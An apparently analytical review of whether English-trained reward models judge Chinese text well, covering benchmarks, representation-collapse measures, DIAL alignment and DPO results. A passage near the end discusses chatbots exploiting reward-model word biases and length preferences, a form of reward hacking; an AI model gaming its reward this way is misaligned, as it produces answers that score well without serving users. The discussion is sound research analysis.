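| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | reasons first | 62.5 | 62.6 | +0.1 |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | reasons first | 81.8 | 73.3 | −8.5 |

Three of the four standard models are close to guessing when they judge writing quality in either language, so the move to Chinese doesn't explain their failure. Skywork's 8B model, for example, does very well on RewardBench but is close to guessing on this task even in English, so it has little ability to lose in Chinese. Training it on more Chinese pairs would help little unless those pairs also taught it about style.

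The two apparent gains in Chinese are doubtful. AceMath and Skywork's 27B model have English scores that are identical to the decimal in seven of the eight genres, probably because of a copying error in the paper. If so, at least one of the two rows is wrong.

Three of the other five models lost 6.5 to 8.5 points in Chinese. Sampling error is about 1.4 points for an English score and 2 for a Chinese one, so losses of this size are unlikely to be chance. The Chinese pairs should also have been easier, assuming that both groups of annotators used the scale in the same way, because the median scores of the better and worse texts were 3 and 1 in Chinese but 3 and 2 in English. So some models that can judge English writing do worse in Chinese, although RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B shows that this isn't inevitable. *Beyond Correctness* doesn't vary the language of the training data, so it can't show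 whether training on Chinese preference pairs would close the gap.

The change from English to Chinese varied by genre. Without the two doubtful models, the average for promotional writing fell from 60.9% in English to 47.6% in Chinese, and all five models did worse. The average for functional writing fell from 66.8% to 59.3%, while fiction hardly changed, at 63.5% and 64.5%. Promotional writing may be harder to judge across languages, perhaps because a slogan that sounds lively on one country's social media can sound stale on another's. But the prompts and texts differ between the languages, and the Chinese part has only about a hundred promotional pairs.

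The scores for the smallest genres mean very little. The paper emphasises one reward model's score of 18.2% on Chinese poetry, where another model scored 90.0%. All but one of the seven Chinese poetry scores are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that the genre has only eleven pairs. If so, the judgement on a single pair changes a model's score by about nine points.

### Answers that slip into another language

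Some faults rarely appear in English preference data. For example, a chatbot answering a Chinese question may switch to English halfway through, or answer in English from the start. Wen and colleagues' annotators scored answers from 0 to 5, and gave an answer in the wrong language 0, the same as a blank page, even if it was otherwise perfect.

An English-trained reward model has probably seen very few pairs that would teach it to prefer a Chinese answer over an English one when the question is in Chinese. It may even favour the English answer, because it can judge that answer's merits more easily. Translated benchmarks are unlikely to reveal the problem, because the translator puts both answers into Chinese. CheemsBench includes some answers with stray foreign words, but Wen and colleagues report scores by task, not separately for answers with this fault.

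Generative judges have an advantage here because developers can tell them what to check. Gureja and colleagues told theirs to check that answers were in the right language, and Wen and colleagues told GPT-4o to consider whether each answer used Chinese properly. A reward model with an output layer usually takes no such instructions, but its developer could first run a language detector and throw out answers in the wrong language. This would require no Chinese preference data.

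Single foreign words are harder to deal with. Many Chinese office workers would naturally write 这个 project 的 deadline 是周五 ("the deadline for this project is Friday"), while 我今天有 fever ("I have a fever today") looks like a machine's mistake. Both sentences mix the two languages, so a detector of mixed language can't separate them. Telling them apart takes knowledge of how people write, which a reward model might get from Chinese pretraining text or from Chinese judges.

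### Cultural and political standards

The sharpest differences concern what an answer ought to say. The drop on CARB, the cultural test described earlier, suggests a weakness here, but such tests mix knowledge of a culture with agreement about its values. A model that has learned that clocks are unlucky gifts in China can still give that fact the wrong weight when two answers differ in other ways.

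Under Wen and colleagues' harmlessness guidelines, answers must adhere to "core socialist values", an official list of principles that the Chinese Communist Party promotes. One would not expect this criterion in English preference data. Most of the other harmlessness rules, such as avoiding discrimination, protecting privacy and excluding violent content, would look familiar to an American annotator.

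An English-trained reward model can't be expected to apply this criterion, however well it reads Chinese. If two answers to a political question are equally clear and accurate, the guidelines could require a choice that nothing in the model's training would predict. Some CheemsBench prompts come from Flames, a Chinese test of value alignment, so the benchmark may well include such cases. Wen and colleagues don't say how many pairs were decided by this criterion. Reward models also did poorly on understanding tasks, so political standards can't explain all their errors.

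Almost any Chinese reader would call it a mistake for a reward model to prefer a garbled answer to a clear one, but some might agree with a model's choice when it departs from an official standard. A company operating in China may need a reward model that follows the standard anyway, while a developer serving Chinese speakers in Singapore or Vancouver may not want one. More Chinese preference data would help each only if the annotators had followed the rules it wants to apply.

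## Whether multilingual base models explain the transfer

English preference pairs don't teach a reward model any Chinese, so any ability to process Chinese must come from its base model. Hong and colleagues argue that English-trained reward models work in other languages because multilingual base models already represent many languages well, and fine-tuning on English preference pairs disturbs those representations less than fine-tuning on pairs in other languages.

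If this argument is right, a developer who wants a Chinese reward model should choose a base model with good Chinese and train it on English pairs. The argument would also explain why, with the 3B base models, English pairs worked better than their Chinese translations.

### How much training changes the hidden states

Hong and colleagues measured the disturbance with BeleBele, a reading-comprehension dataset with the same passages in 122 language variants. They ran passages through each reward model in English, Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. For each passage, they stacked the five final hidden states, one per language, as the rows of a matrix and calculated its singular values.

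Singular values describe how the rows spread out. The largest, σ1, measures how strongly the rows lie along one shared direction, and the other four measure what is left along directions at right angles to it. The team's measure is the largest value's share of the total:

f = σ1 / (σ1 + σ2 + σ3 + σ4 + σ5)

Five identical rows lie along a single direction, so f is 1. Five rows of equal length at right angles to one another have equal singular values, so f is 0.2, the lowest possible value.

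Suppose a base model gives singular values of 3, 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for a passage. They add up to 5, so f is 3/5, or 0.60. After preference training, the values are 4.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. They still add up to 5, but f is now 4.6/5, or 0.92. Hong and colleagues would read this as a collapse, in which the five languages have nearly the same representation and the model has lost distinctions that the base model made.

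With both 3B base models, the English-trained reward model stayed closest to the original model's value of f, and the Korean-trained one moved furthest towards collapse. Both patterns were stronger with Llama than with Qwen.

The accuracy scores fit this quite well. The English-trained models had the highest average accuracy over the four translated tests, at 75.0% for Llama and 75.5% for Qwen. The Korean-trained models averaged 69.2% with Llama, within half a point of the lowest score, and 70.4% with Qwen, which was the lowest. But this is a correlation across five training languages and two base models, and something else could have caused both the collapse and the lower accuracy.

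Machine translation is one possible explanation for English's lead on both measures, because only the English pairs were not translated. Awkward translations might cause larger changes in the hidden states and also teach the model worse judgement, which would put English ahead even if the choice of language made no difference.

Translating the English pairs into Korean and back, then training on the result, would help to test this. Wu and colleagues put the fine-tuning data for their summarising chatbots through such a round trip. It did far less harm than replacing the original data with translations from another language, which suggests that differences in content and style mattered more than translation errors. That result concerns chatbots and a different translator, so it makes translation errors a less likely cause here but doesn't rule them out.

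Some of the accuracy scores don't fit the explanation. With the 7B Qwen, English was only the fourth-best training language for Chinese text, and Hong and colleagues don't plot f for that model, only for the 3B ones. English training also gave the worst Chinese Chat scores with all three base models, although preserving the base model's knowledge should help there too.

### What f cannot distinguish

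A rise in f can also be harmless. Imagine a model with only two languages, whose hidden states contain two numbers. The first number shows the language and the second shows the quality of the answer:

| Answer | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Good | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Bad | (1, −1) | (−1, −1) |

An output layer that uses only the second number ranks the answers correctly in both languages. The two versions of the good answer are at right angles, so f is 0.5, the minimum for two rows.

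If training sets the first number to zero, both versions of the good answer become (0, 1) and f rises to 1. The two languages are no longer distinguishable, but every ranking is still correct. If training instead sets the second number to zero, the two versions become (1, 0) and (−1, 0). These lie on one line, so f is again 1, but the reward model can't distinguish good answers from bad ones.

So f can't show whether a reward model has lost something it needs. It can also stay the same while the individual hidden states change a lot, so it measures spread more than preservation. A better test would compare good and bad answers within each language and check whether training kept their hidden states apart.

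### Token embeddings and the missing control

For the other half of their argument, that multilingual base models represent these languages well, Hong and colleagues looked at token embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers with which a model represents one token. Many models use the same embeddings to predict the next token, giving token i the score

h · e_i = ‖h‖ ‖e_i‖ cos θ_i

where h is the hidden state, e_i is the token's embedding and θ_i is the angle between them. The length of the embedding, ‖e_i‖, is called its norm. Tokens that appear often in pretraining get many more useful updates than rare ones, so differences in their norms can reveal which languages a model has practised.

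Hong and colleagues picked out tokens that belong to only one of the five languages and compared their norms in four models. In OLMo-1B and SmolLM-1.7B, which were trained mainly on English text, the English tokens had a clearly different distribution of norms from the other tokens, especially the Korean and Chinese ones. In Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, all five languages had similar distributions. The team infers from this that Qwen and Llama produce detailed hidden states in each language, and that these are worth preserving.

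This conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. Similar embedding norms suggest that Qwen and Llama were trained on plenty of Chinese text, as one would expect from their pretraining data. A model could have well-trained embeddings for every character in 恳请批准为盼 and still not represent how odd the phrase looks on WeChat.

Hong and colleagues also count the four public models they tested as support, because those models have multilingual bases too. But none of the four has an English-only base for comparison. They credit Self-Taught-Llama-70B's top scores in all four translated languages to extensive multilingual pretraining. ArmoRM and OffsetBias also come from the Llama family but are almost nine times smaller, so size could explain the difference just as well.

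The direct control would be to train reward models from OLMo and SmolLM on the same English pairs, which Hong and colleagues didn't do. If those reward models judged English well but scored near chance in Chinese, the case that multilingual base models explain the transfer would be much stronger. A cleaner experiment would continue pretraining one copy of OLMo on Chinese text and another on the same amount of English. Reward models built from the two copies would then differ only in how much Chinese was in their base models' pretraining data.

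A reward model that couldn't read Chinese might still score above 50% by recognising working code, comparing numbers or preferring longer answers. The dialogue reward models that Wu and colleagues trained agreed with a rule based only on length 72.6% of the time, whereas two unrelated judges of the same accuracy would agree 56.6% of the time. Some transfer may therefore need no knowledge of the second language, and the control would have to include pairs of similar length, without code or numbers.

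### Gemma as a partial control

Google's first Gemma models come close to the missing control, a base model that is not multilingual. NVIDIA's *Gemma Model Card* lists the model's output as English text. This suggests that Gemma was trained mainly on English, though the data may well have included some Chinese.

A developer used Gemma to make the reward models RM-Gemma-2B and RM-Gemma-7B. According to the Hugging Face model card *RM-Gemma-7B*, the larger model's training data included three English datasets: HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, and the Stanford Human Preferences dataset of Reddit answers. Wen and colleagues tested both models on CheemsBench. The table compares their results, in percentages, with those of similarly sized reward models built on Chinese-made base models.

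| Reward model | Base model | Public prompts | User prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Gemma-2B | Gemma | 66.2 | 63.3 |
| InternLM2-1.8B-Reward | InternLM2 | 64.2 | 61.9 |
| RM-Gemma-7B | Gemma | 70.0 | 67.8 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | InternLM2 | 71.2 | 64.4 |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | Qwen2 | 70.8 | 64.7 |

The smaller Gemma model is slightly ahead of its InternLM2 counterpart. The larger Gemma model is about a point behind the two Chinese-made models on public prompts and three points ahead on user prompts. If the amount of Chinese in the base model largely determined how well a reward model judges Chinese, the Gemma models should have done worse.

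The comparison is loose because the preference data differs as well. InternLM2 reward models also did unusually well on the Chinese votes from Chatbot Arena, so the ranking could change on another test. Still, a developer can evidently get a usable Chinese judge from a base model that wasn't meant for Chinese. How much Chinese the base model needs is unknown.

The size of the base model has a clearer effect. Wen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters as reward models on their Chinese preference data, and accuracy rose considerably with size.

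They also found no significant difference between starting from the plain pretrained models and from the Instruct versions. This eases the concern that reward models like those of Hong and colleagues get their ability to judge Chinese from preferences learned in earlier chat tuning. The concern remains, though, because training on Chinese pairs could have made up for anything the plain models lacked.

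### The same base with very different results

Two reward models built by different developers from the same small Gemma model got very different results on CheemsBench. Hugging Face's *RM-Gemma-2B* and *Gemma-2B-rewardmodel-ft* both give gemma-2b-it, the chat version of Gemma 2B, as the starting point. The table also includes four other reward models from the Gemma-2B-rewardmodel-ft developer's collection. All figures are percentages.

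| Reward model | RewardBench (English) | Public prompts | User prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Gemma-2B | 65.4 | 66.2 | 63.3 |
| Gemma-2B-rewardmodel-ft | 80.5 | 49.4 | 47.3 |
| GRM-Gemma-2B-rewardmodel-ft | 84.5 | 50.9 | 47.0 |
| GRM-Gemma2-2B-rewardmodel-ft | 88.4 | 47.1 | 48.0 |
| GRM-Llama3-8B-distill | 86.2 | 53.1 | 54.8 |
| GRM-Llama3-8B-rewardmodel-ft | 91.5 | 72.8 | 68.8 |

RM-Gemma-2B has by far the lowest English score, yet it beats Gemma-2B-rewardmodel-ft by about 16 points on both sets of Chinese prompts. GRM-Gemma-2B-rewardmodel-ft also descends from gemma-2b-it, through an intermediate model described in Hugging Face's *GRM-Gemma-2B-sftreg*. Like Gemma-2B-rewardmodel-ft, it scores close to chance in Chinese.

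Taken at face value, these scores mean that fine-tuning can destroy transfer even when the base model allows it. RM-Gemma-2B learned from about 250,000 pairs, according to a copy of its model card in Hugging Face's *Reward Model Overview*. The other two finished their training on the Skywork preference data, which is also English. Training on the Skywork pairs might teach a small model cues that work well on RewardBench but have no counterpart in Chinese.

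But the Skywork data can't be the whole cause, because the large Qwen model that Wen and colleagues trained on it did well on the same Chinese prompts. Small Gemma models don't always fail after English training either, as RM-Gemma-2B shows.

A fault in the evaluation could also explain the scores near chance, since all four reward models with such scores come from one developer's collection. One of them, GRM-Llama3-8B-distill, starts from an 8B Llama model, and every other 8B Llama reward model in the study scored between 71% and 74% on public prompts. It would be surprising if English training had ruined the Chinese of this one alone. If the testing software had failed to load a model's trained output layer and used random weights instead, the model would have scored near 50%.

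The developer's Hugging Face card for *GRM-Gemma-2B-rewardmodel-ft* also tells users to turn off quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, because it lowers the RewardBench score. The cards for the other two small Gemma models give the same warning. Wen and colleagues don't report which setting they used. Quantisation alone seems unlikely to reduce a score of 80% to chance level, but these models' scores do depend on how they are run.

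The high English scores don't rule out a fault, because Wen and colleagues may have copied them from published results. Their figures for GPT-4o (84.6%) and another reward model, FsfairX (84.4%), are identical to those on one of the developer's model cards.

A loading fault seems at least as likely as a real failure of transfer. Running the models without quantisation on both CheemsBench and RewardBench, using the same software, would help settle the question. If the Chinese scores stayed near 50% while the English scores were normal, that would be good evidence that fine-tuning can undo what the base model provides. Until then, RM-Gemma-2B's result is the more useful part of the comparison, because a loading fault could hardly produce a score well above chance.

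### Pretraining frequency and grammar

If the base model explains transfer, languages that are more common in its pretraining data might transfer better. Wu and colleagues looked for this pattern in their summarisation experiments with mT5. From most to least common in mT5's pretraining data, their six languages are English, Russian, Spanish, German, Turkish and Vietnamese. This order didn't match how useful each language was as a source of reward models. Russian generally transferred poorly despite being the second most common, and reward models trained on Vietnamese, the least common of the six, helped English summaries most under reinforcement learning.

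Similarity between languages didn't predict transfer either. The team used the World Atlas of Language Structures, a database of features of grammar and sound, and found 123 features with entries for all six languages. For each feature, they compared the win rates of language pairs that share it with those of pairs that don't.

Four features were statistically significant at the 5% level. With 123 tests, chance alone would produce about six such results, so these four are not evidence of a real effect. None remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Two of the four concern sounds, which could hardly matter to a model that processes only text.

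These results don't refute the base-model explanation. Perhaps extra pretraining text makes little difference past a certain amount, and all six languages have enough. Differences in the amount or quality of the human ratings could also have hidden an effect of pretraining frequency. And the team ranked languages mainly as sources of transfer, whereas Chinese matters here as a target. But the results mean that a developer can't predict how well a reward model will transfer to Chinese from the amount of Chinese in its base model's pretraining text, or from how much Chinese grammar differs from English.

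### Making English and Chinese look alike

Wu and Choudhury intervened on the hidden states instead of only measuring them. Their method is called DIAL (Domain Invariant Alignment for Language). For each prompt x and answer y, its critic, the second output that tries to tell English from Chinese, computes a number d(x, y) from the hidden state. The critic learns to make this quantity as large as possible:

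L_lang = E_English[d(x, y)] − E_Chinese[d(x, y)]

The critic could inflate the difference simply by multiplying all its numbers by a hundred. To prevent this, training subtracts a penalty from the critic's objective:

λ · E[(‖∇d‖ − 1)²]

where ∇d describes how fast d changes as the hidden state changes, and λ, set to 1 in these experiments, is the weight of the penalty. With the rate of change held near 1, the largest difference the critic can find approximates the Wasserstein distance between the two languages, the same W as in the inequality on transfer error.

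Training changes the base model's hidden states to reduce L_lang. At the same time, the base model and the ordinary output layer learn from the English pairs through the usual Bradley-Terry loss, L_pref.

L_lang brings English and Chinese together, and L_pref separates good English answers from bad ones. If the two languages align properly, good Chinese answers should end up near good English ones.

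The table shows accuracy, in per cent, on the Chinese translations from the three Reddit forums. The first row gives results for Gemma-2B without preference training, which the researchers prompted to reason and choose the better answer.

| Method | Legal advice | Science | Simple explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting the untrained base model | 60 | 55 | 51 |
| English pairs only | 61 | 59 | 68 |
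| English pairs, plus practice at writing the preferred English answers | 64 | 56 | 61 |
| English pairs, plus next-token prediction on Chinese text | 65 | 61 | 61 |
| DIAL | 68 | 62 | 67 |

English training raised accuracy on simple explanations from 51% to 68% without any Chinese data. The base model's hidden states must therefore have contained information useful for judging Chinese answers that prompting failed to bring out, even if that information was only the answers' length. English training raised accuracy on legal questions by just one point.

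DIAL scored seven points higher than English training alone on legal questions and three points higher on science. The legal gain is less certain than its size suggests, because the standard errors are about two points for English training and three for DIAL. DIAL made no real difference on simple explanations, where English training had already matched training on translated pairs.

Part of DIAL's advantage could come from exposure to Chinese text. To test this, the fourth row gives results for models trained to predict the next token of the same Chinese posts. They did better than plain English training on law and science but seven points worse on simple explanations. Averaged over the three forums, they scored 62.3%, compared with 62.7% for plain English training and 65.7% for DIAL. Aligning the two languages therefore seems to help more than extra training on Chinese text.

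The third row bears on Hong and colleagues' claim that a reward model should preserve its base model's representations. Continuing to train the model to generate text during preference training should keep its hidden states useful for generation. The GRM models are trained with the same technique. Here it raised accuracy on legal questions by three points but lowered it by three on science and seven on simple explanations. The text-generation training was all in English, so it may have done little to preserve the model's Chinese, but the result does not support the idea that preservation improves transfer.

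DIAL's success is harder to reconcile with that idea. If DIAL worked perfectly on matching translations, a passage would have nearly the same hidden state in English and Chinese. The measure f would then be close to 1, which Hong and colleagues treat as a harmful collapse. Yet with DIAL, accuracy in Chinese rose on two forums and hardly changed on the third.

Both teams could be right if they observed different kinds of collapse. DIAL is meant to remove information that identifies the language while L_pref protects information that identifies quality, like setting only the first number to zero in the two-number example. Training on machine-translated Korean might instead damage information about quality. Measuring f and the separation between good and bad answers in the same reward models would test this.

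Wu and Choudhury give some visual evidence for their account, using Korean legal questions. They plotted the hidden states in two dimensions at several points in training. At the start, the English and Korean texts formed separate groups. Ordinary training on English separated good English answers from bad ones but left the Korean answers mixed. With DIAL, good answers in both languages moved closer together, and so did bad ones. Such plots can distort distances, and Chinese might look different, but these suggest that Gemma-2B doesn't align English and Korean on its own.

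A better base model might need less help from DIAL. DIAL's average gain over ordinary training on English was 5.7 points in Korean, 3.7 in Thai and 3.0 in Chinese. Wu and Choudhury suggest that Chinese gained least because it is more common in pretraining data. But ordinary training on English had the same average accuracy in Thai and Chinese, 62.7%, although Thai is surely much rarer online. As in the experiments with mT5, a language's frequency is at best a rough guide to how well training on English transfers to it.

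DIAL can also align the languages wrongly. The critic compares whole collections of English and Chinese text without information about which Chinese answers are good, so the base model could in principle pass this comparison while placing bad Chinese answers near good English ones. Wu and Choudhury acknowledge this risk and recommend more varied text in the target language to reduce it. A developer would still need some labelled Chinese pairs to check that good Chinese answers had been matched with good English ones.

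## Whether a transferred reward model improves Chinese outputs

Developers use reward models to improve a chatbot's answers, but a reward model's accuracy on preference pairs only roughly predicts how much the answers will improve.

### Why accuracy and usefulness can differ

In best-of-n, the user sees only the answer that the reward model scores highest, so a reward model with higher pairwise accuracy can still select a worse answer. Suppose a chatbot writes 32 answers to a prompt, which make 496 pairs. One reward model ranks 31 of the answers perfectly but gives its top score to the worst one, which is gibberish. It gets only the 31 pairs containing that answer wrong, so its accuracy is 94%, but the user sees gibberish. Another reward model always gives the best answer the top score and ranks the rest at random. This model shows the user the best answer even though its accuracy is only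 about 53%.

Real reward models are less extreme, but the example shows that it matters where the errors fall. Reinforcement learning adds another problem, because a chatbot that drifts towards whatever the reward model overrates may write answers unlike any in the test set.

A reward model can rank DPO training pairs more accurately when each pair consists of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of several answers. If quality and scores both follow bell curves and the chatbot writes four answers, a reward model that ranks 67% of random pairs correctly would rank about 79% of the highest-lowest pairs correctly. A reward model that ranks 55% of random pairs correctly would reach only about 59%.

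The result also depends on the chatbot. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned their summarising chatbots on translated data, the chatbots got worse, and so did the summaries chosen by best-of-n. Reinforcement learning was mostly less affected, probably because it changes what the chatbot writes, whereas best-of-n can only choose among the summaries the chatbot produces.

### Accuracy rankings and win-rate rankings

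In their summarisation experiments, Wu and colleagues tested whether a reward model's accuracy predicts its usefulness. For each summary language, they ranked the reward models' source languages twice, first by the models' accuracy on human ratings and then by how much the models improved the chatbot's summaries. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of source languages that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

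Tau averaged 0.1 for both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. The two rankings therefore agreed on which of two source languages was better only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

This estimate is noisy. For two unrelated rankings of six languages, tau has a standard deviation of about 0.36, and averaging over six languages reduces that to 0.15 at best. The true relationship could be zero or moderately positive. Inconsistent judging is probably not the main reason the figure is low, because the two language-model judges, PaLM-2-L and GPT-4, agreed 78% of the time on which of two source languages was better.

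The way accuracy was measured is a bigger problem. Each summary was labelled "good" or "bad", so accuracy depended on whether its score fell on the right side of a cut-off. A reward model that put nearly every summary above the cut-off would have low accuracy, but could still rank several summaries of the same article correctly, which is all that best-of-n requires. The Vietnamese-trained model, for example, was about as accurate in Vietnamese as always guessing the more common label, yet it helped improve summaries. The low tau is therefore weaker evidence against pairwise accuracy than it appears.

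A test on Chatbot Arena gave a more favourable result for accuracy. Frick and colleagues call a full training run the gold standard for evaluating a reward model, but too expensive to do routinely, so they look for cheaper measures that predict its outcome. According to LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, accuracy on human votes was the best predictor of how much people liked the chatbots after DPO. The other measures included how confidently a reward model separates the chatbots. The result isn't specific to Chinese, but it suggests that accuracy is informative when the test resembles the way developers will use the reward model.

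### Whether a foreign reward model is harder to exploit

Wu and colleagues suggest why a reward model from another language sometimes gives better results than one trained in the chatbot's own language. Every reward model probably overrates certain words that happened to be common in the preferred answers in its training data. A chatbot can exploit this by using those words more often, but it has less opportunity when it writes in a different language from the reward model's training data, because it rarely produces those words.

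A reward model trained on Chinese preference pairs might learn to overrate 希望对您有所帮助 ("I hope this helps you"), and a Chinese chatbot trained with it could then add the phrase to every answer. A reward model trained on English pairs might overrate "I hope this helps", which the chatbot would seldom write when answering in Chinese. But a multilingual base model may give the two phrases similar hidden states, and the bias would then transfer along with the useful judgements. A preference for long answers would also transfer, since it doesn't depend on particular words.

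To test the idea, the team fitted a linear regression to the reward models' scores in each language, using a bag-of-words model, which counts words and ignores their order. It explained 65% of the variation in scores (R²) when a reward model judged its own language and 63% when it judged another.

A two-point difference is very weak support. It is in the predicted direction, but the paper gives no margin of error for it. The difference could also arise because reward models are usually less accurate outside the language they were trained on. If this makes their scores more erratic, any regression will predict them less well. A link between scores and particular words is also not necessarily a fault, because some words are more common in good summaries.

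The other evidence is no stronger. Own-language reward models looked better when a reward model trained in that language judged the outputs than when PaLM-2-L or GPT-4 did. But the judge appears to have been the same reward model that guided the chatbot. Best-of-n picks the output that the guiding model scores highest, so no other choice could have received a higher score from it. Wu and colleagues also report that reward models trained on translated data did slightly worse than direct transfer, but they acknowledge that bad translation could explain this.

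Later, they check whether win rates depend on how far training moved the chatbots from their starting point. They find no clear relationship and conclude that they "do not observe reward over-optimization". This doesn't rule out their explanation, because the check combines all the language pairs and doesn't compare own-language with foreign reward models. A direct test would increase n in best-of-n from 4 to 1,000 or more and have people judge the results. If the explanation is right, the own-language reward model's choices should stop improving or get worse at a smaller n than the foreign model's.

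### Training a Chinese chatbot with English-trained labels

Hong and colleagues used their reward models to train a chatbot in Chinese. They translated 10,000 prompts from the English dataset UltraFeedback into Chinese, Spanish, Italian and Korean. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote four answers to each prompt, and the team used DPO to train the same model for one pass on the answers the reward model scored highest and lowest.

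The experiment compared two versions of the chatbot in each language. One learned from pairs labelled by the English-trained reward model, and the other from pairs labelled by a reward model trained on translated data in that language. Both versions answered 805 translated prompts, and GPT-4o compared each answer with one by GPT-4 Turbo. The win rates are averages over five runs.

Labels from the English-trained reward model improved on the original Qwen in all four languages, with the largest gain, 9.3 percentage points, in Spanish. The paper's introduction gives an average gain of 9.5% across the four languages, which can't be in percentage points if the largest was 9.3.

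The English-trained reward model's labels also gave better results than the translated-data model's in Spanish, Italian and Korean, but the two tied in Chinese. The table compares these results with the reward models' accuracy on the translated RewardBench. Each number is how many points the English-trained model was ahead or behind.

| Language | All categories, Llama-3.2-3B | All categories, Qwen2.5-3B | Chat, Llama-3.2-3B | Chat, Qwen2.5-3B | Chatbot trained on English-trained model's labels |
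|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | +4.3 | +2.6 | +7.2 | +2.0 | better |
| Italian | +6.0 | +3.2 | +7.6 | +6.1 | better |
| Korean | +4.3 | +4.3 | +0.2 | +2.3 | better |
| Chinese | +4.6 | +2.8 | −14.0 | −11.1 | tied |

Judging by average accuracy, the English-trained model should have won in Chinese too, since its lead there was about as large as in Spanish. Its lead on Reasoning was largest in Chinese, but on Chat it was far behind in Chinese and ahead in the other three languages. UltraFeedback and the 805 test prompts consist largely of general requests, so Chat accuracy may well matter more here than accuracy on mathematics and code. Four languages are too few to confirm this, but the results are a good reason to look at the category closest to the intended use instead of the average.

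The gain over the original chatbot in Chinese is surprising, because the 3B English-trained models got only 55% to 59% of the Chinese Chat pairs right, and picking the highest- and lowest-scoring of four answers shouldn't raise that accuracy much. Translation errors in the test may have made the models look worse than they are. For DPO, they scored answers that Qwen had written directly in Chinese.

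The gain could also come partly from longer answers. If the reward model gives long answers higher scores, the chatbot will learn to write them, and a model acting as judge may then score them higher for their length. A useful control would be to train a third version of the chatbot on the same pairs, labelled by length alone.

Other work shows how large this effect can be. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* takes its reward from a chatbot already trained with DPO in English, using the formula β log(π(y | x_en)/π_ref(y | x_en)) − α|y|, where x_en is the English prompt with a request to answer in the target language and α|y| is a length penalty. The average gain across the languages it trained on, which didn't include Chinese, fell from 12.7 to 6.0 points when the evaluation controlled for length.

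### How far to trust GPT-4o's verdict

Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their results rely on OpenAI's models being good at these languages, and that language models have biases as judges. Wu and colleagues found that PaLM-2-L and GPT-4 agreed with people on 62% to 69% of summary comparisons in English and Spanish, about as often as people agreed with one another. They had no such figures for Chinese.

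CheemsBench gives some idea of how well GPT-4o judges Chinese. GPT-4o agreed with the annotators on 64% to 73% of the pairs, depending on the type of prompt and on which of two conflicting sets of figures in the paper is right. Wen and colleagues also found that GPT-4o tended to prefer whichever answer came later, while people showed no clear preference for either position. Both favoured the longer answer when it was moderately longer, but people preferred the shorter one when the difference was very large.

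An unreliable judge makes real differences look smaller. If GPT-4o agrees with Chinese readers 70% of the time and its errors are random, a true gap of 10 points between two chatbots would show up as about 4. Sampling error on 805 prompts can be as much as 1.8 points, so the tie in Chinese could hide a difference that readers would notice. The errors may also not be random. If GPT-4o applies English standards to Chinese answers, it will tend to favor answers from a chatbot trained with an English reward model.

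The tie is also not evidence about native Chinese data, because both reward models learned from the same English judgements and the prompts were also translated.

### Choosing the best of 32 Chinese answers

Wen and colleagues tested 26 open reward models on three tasks to find which benchmark best predicts a reward model's performance in best-of-32 selection. They had people judge the Chinese answers the models chose.

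The human evaluation used 87 Chinese instructions that aren't in CheemsBench. Qwen2-72B-Instruct wrote one baseline answer to each instruction and 32 more. Annotators gave each of the 32 answers +1 if it was better than the baseline and −1 if it wasn't. Each reward model then chose one answer per instruction, and the researchers calculated how often its choices beat the baseline. Since the same chatbot wrote all the answers, a random choice would win about half the time, or somewhat less if ties are common.

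The other two tasks used MT-bench, a set of two-turn conversations in English, and its Chinese version, MT-bench-zh. The smaller Qwen2-7B-Instruct wrote the answers, and GPT-4o judged the ones the reward models chose.

The team then ranked the reward models by their results on each task and compared these rankings with those from several benchmarks. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. CheemsBench predicted the results better than RewardBench did on all three tasks. It also did better than *RMB*, a benchmark with 49 real-world scenarios that includes both pairwise and best-of-n tests. Wen and colleagues don't print exact values, but the scale on their plot runs from 0.2 to 0.8, so even the highest correlation was probably well below 1.

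A version of CheemsBench with GPT-4o's labels in place of the human ones gave worse predictions. Both versions used the same prompts and answers, so this is good evidence that human labels make a benchmark more useful.

It is unclear whether CheemsBench's Chinese text makes it a better predictor than RewardBench. CheemsBench predicted results better even on the English MT-bench, and knowledge of Chinese readers' tastes could hardly explain that. Its advantage may come partly from having five answers to each prompt, which resembles best-of-n sampling more closely than RewardBench's pairs do. An English benchmark built the same way might predict Chinese results nearly as well.

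The human results are also imprecise, since 87 instructions leave a sampling error of about five points on each reward model's win rate. Comparisons between the models are more reliable because they all chose from the same answers, but the order of models with similar results is still uncertain. The annotators may also have applied the standards behind CheemsBench, which would raise the benchmark's correlation with their scores.

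The four reward models that scored near chance on CheemsBench may have done so because of a loading fault. If they were among the 26 and the same fault occurred in the best-of-32 runs, they would have done badly in both, and CheemsBench would look like a better predictor than it is.

### Choosing a reward model by its English score

A developer choosing a reward model for Chinese will often have only its RewardBench score. Wen and colleagues list RewardBench and CheemsBench scores for 23 open reward models with an output layer. The rank correlation between RewardBench scores and CheemsBench's overall score, which averages accuracy and exact match, works out at 0.63, or 0.64 without the four suspect models. Overall, a high English score is therefore a fairly good sign of a high Chinese score, mostly because the top three models in English also lead in Chinese and several weak models are weak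 in both.

English scores do not help a developer choose a reward model for Chinese from among models with similar English scores. Nine of the 23 models score between 89% and 93.1% on RewardBench, and the correlation between their English and Chinese scores is about −0.5. OffsetBias has the lowest English score of the nine and the highest overall score in Chinese. The negative sign could be chance, since there are so few models and their Chinese scores are close together.

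Even a large lead in English can disappear in Chinese. RM-Gemma-7B scores 69.5% on RewardBench, over 20 points below InternLM2-20B-Reward, but its overall CheemsBench score is slightly higher (47.1 against 45.7). If CheemsBench predicts best-of-32 results as well as Wen and colleagues report, a developer would do better to test a few reward models on native Chinese pairs than to rely on the English ranking.

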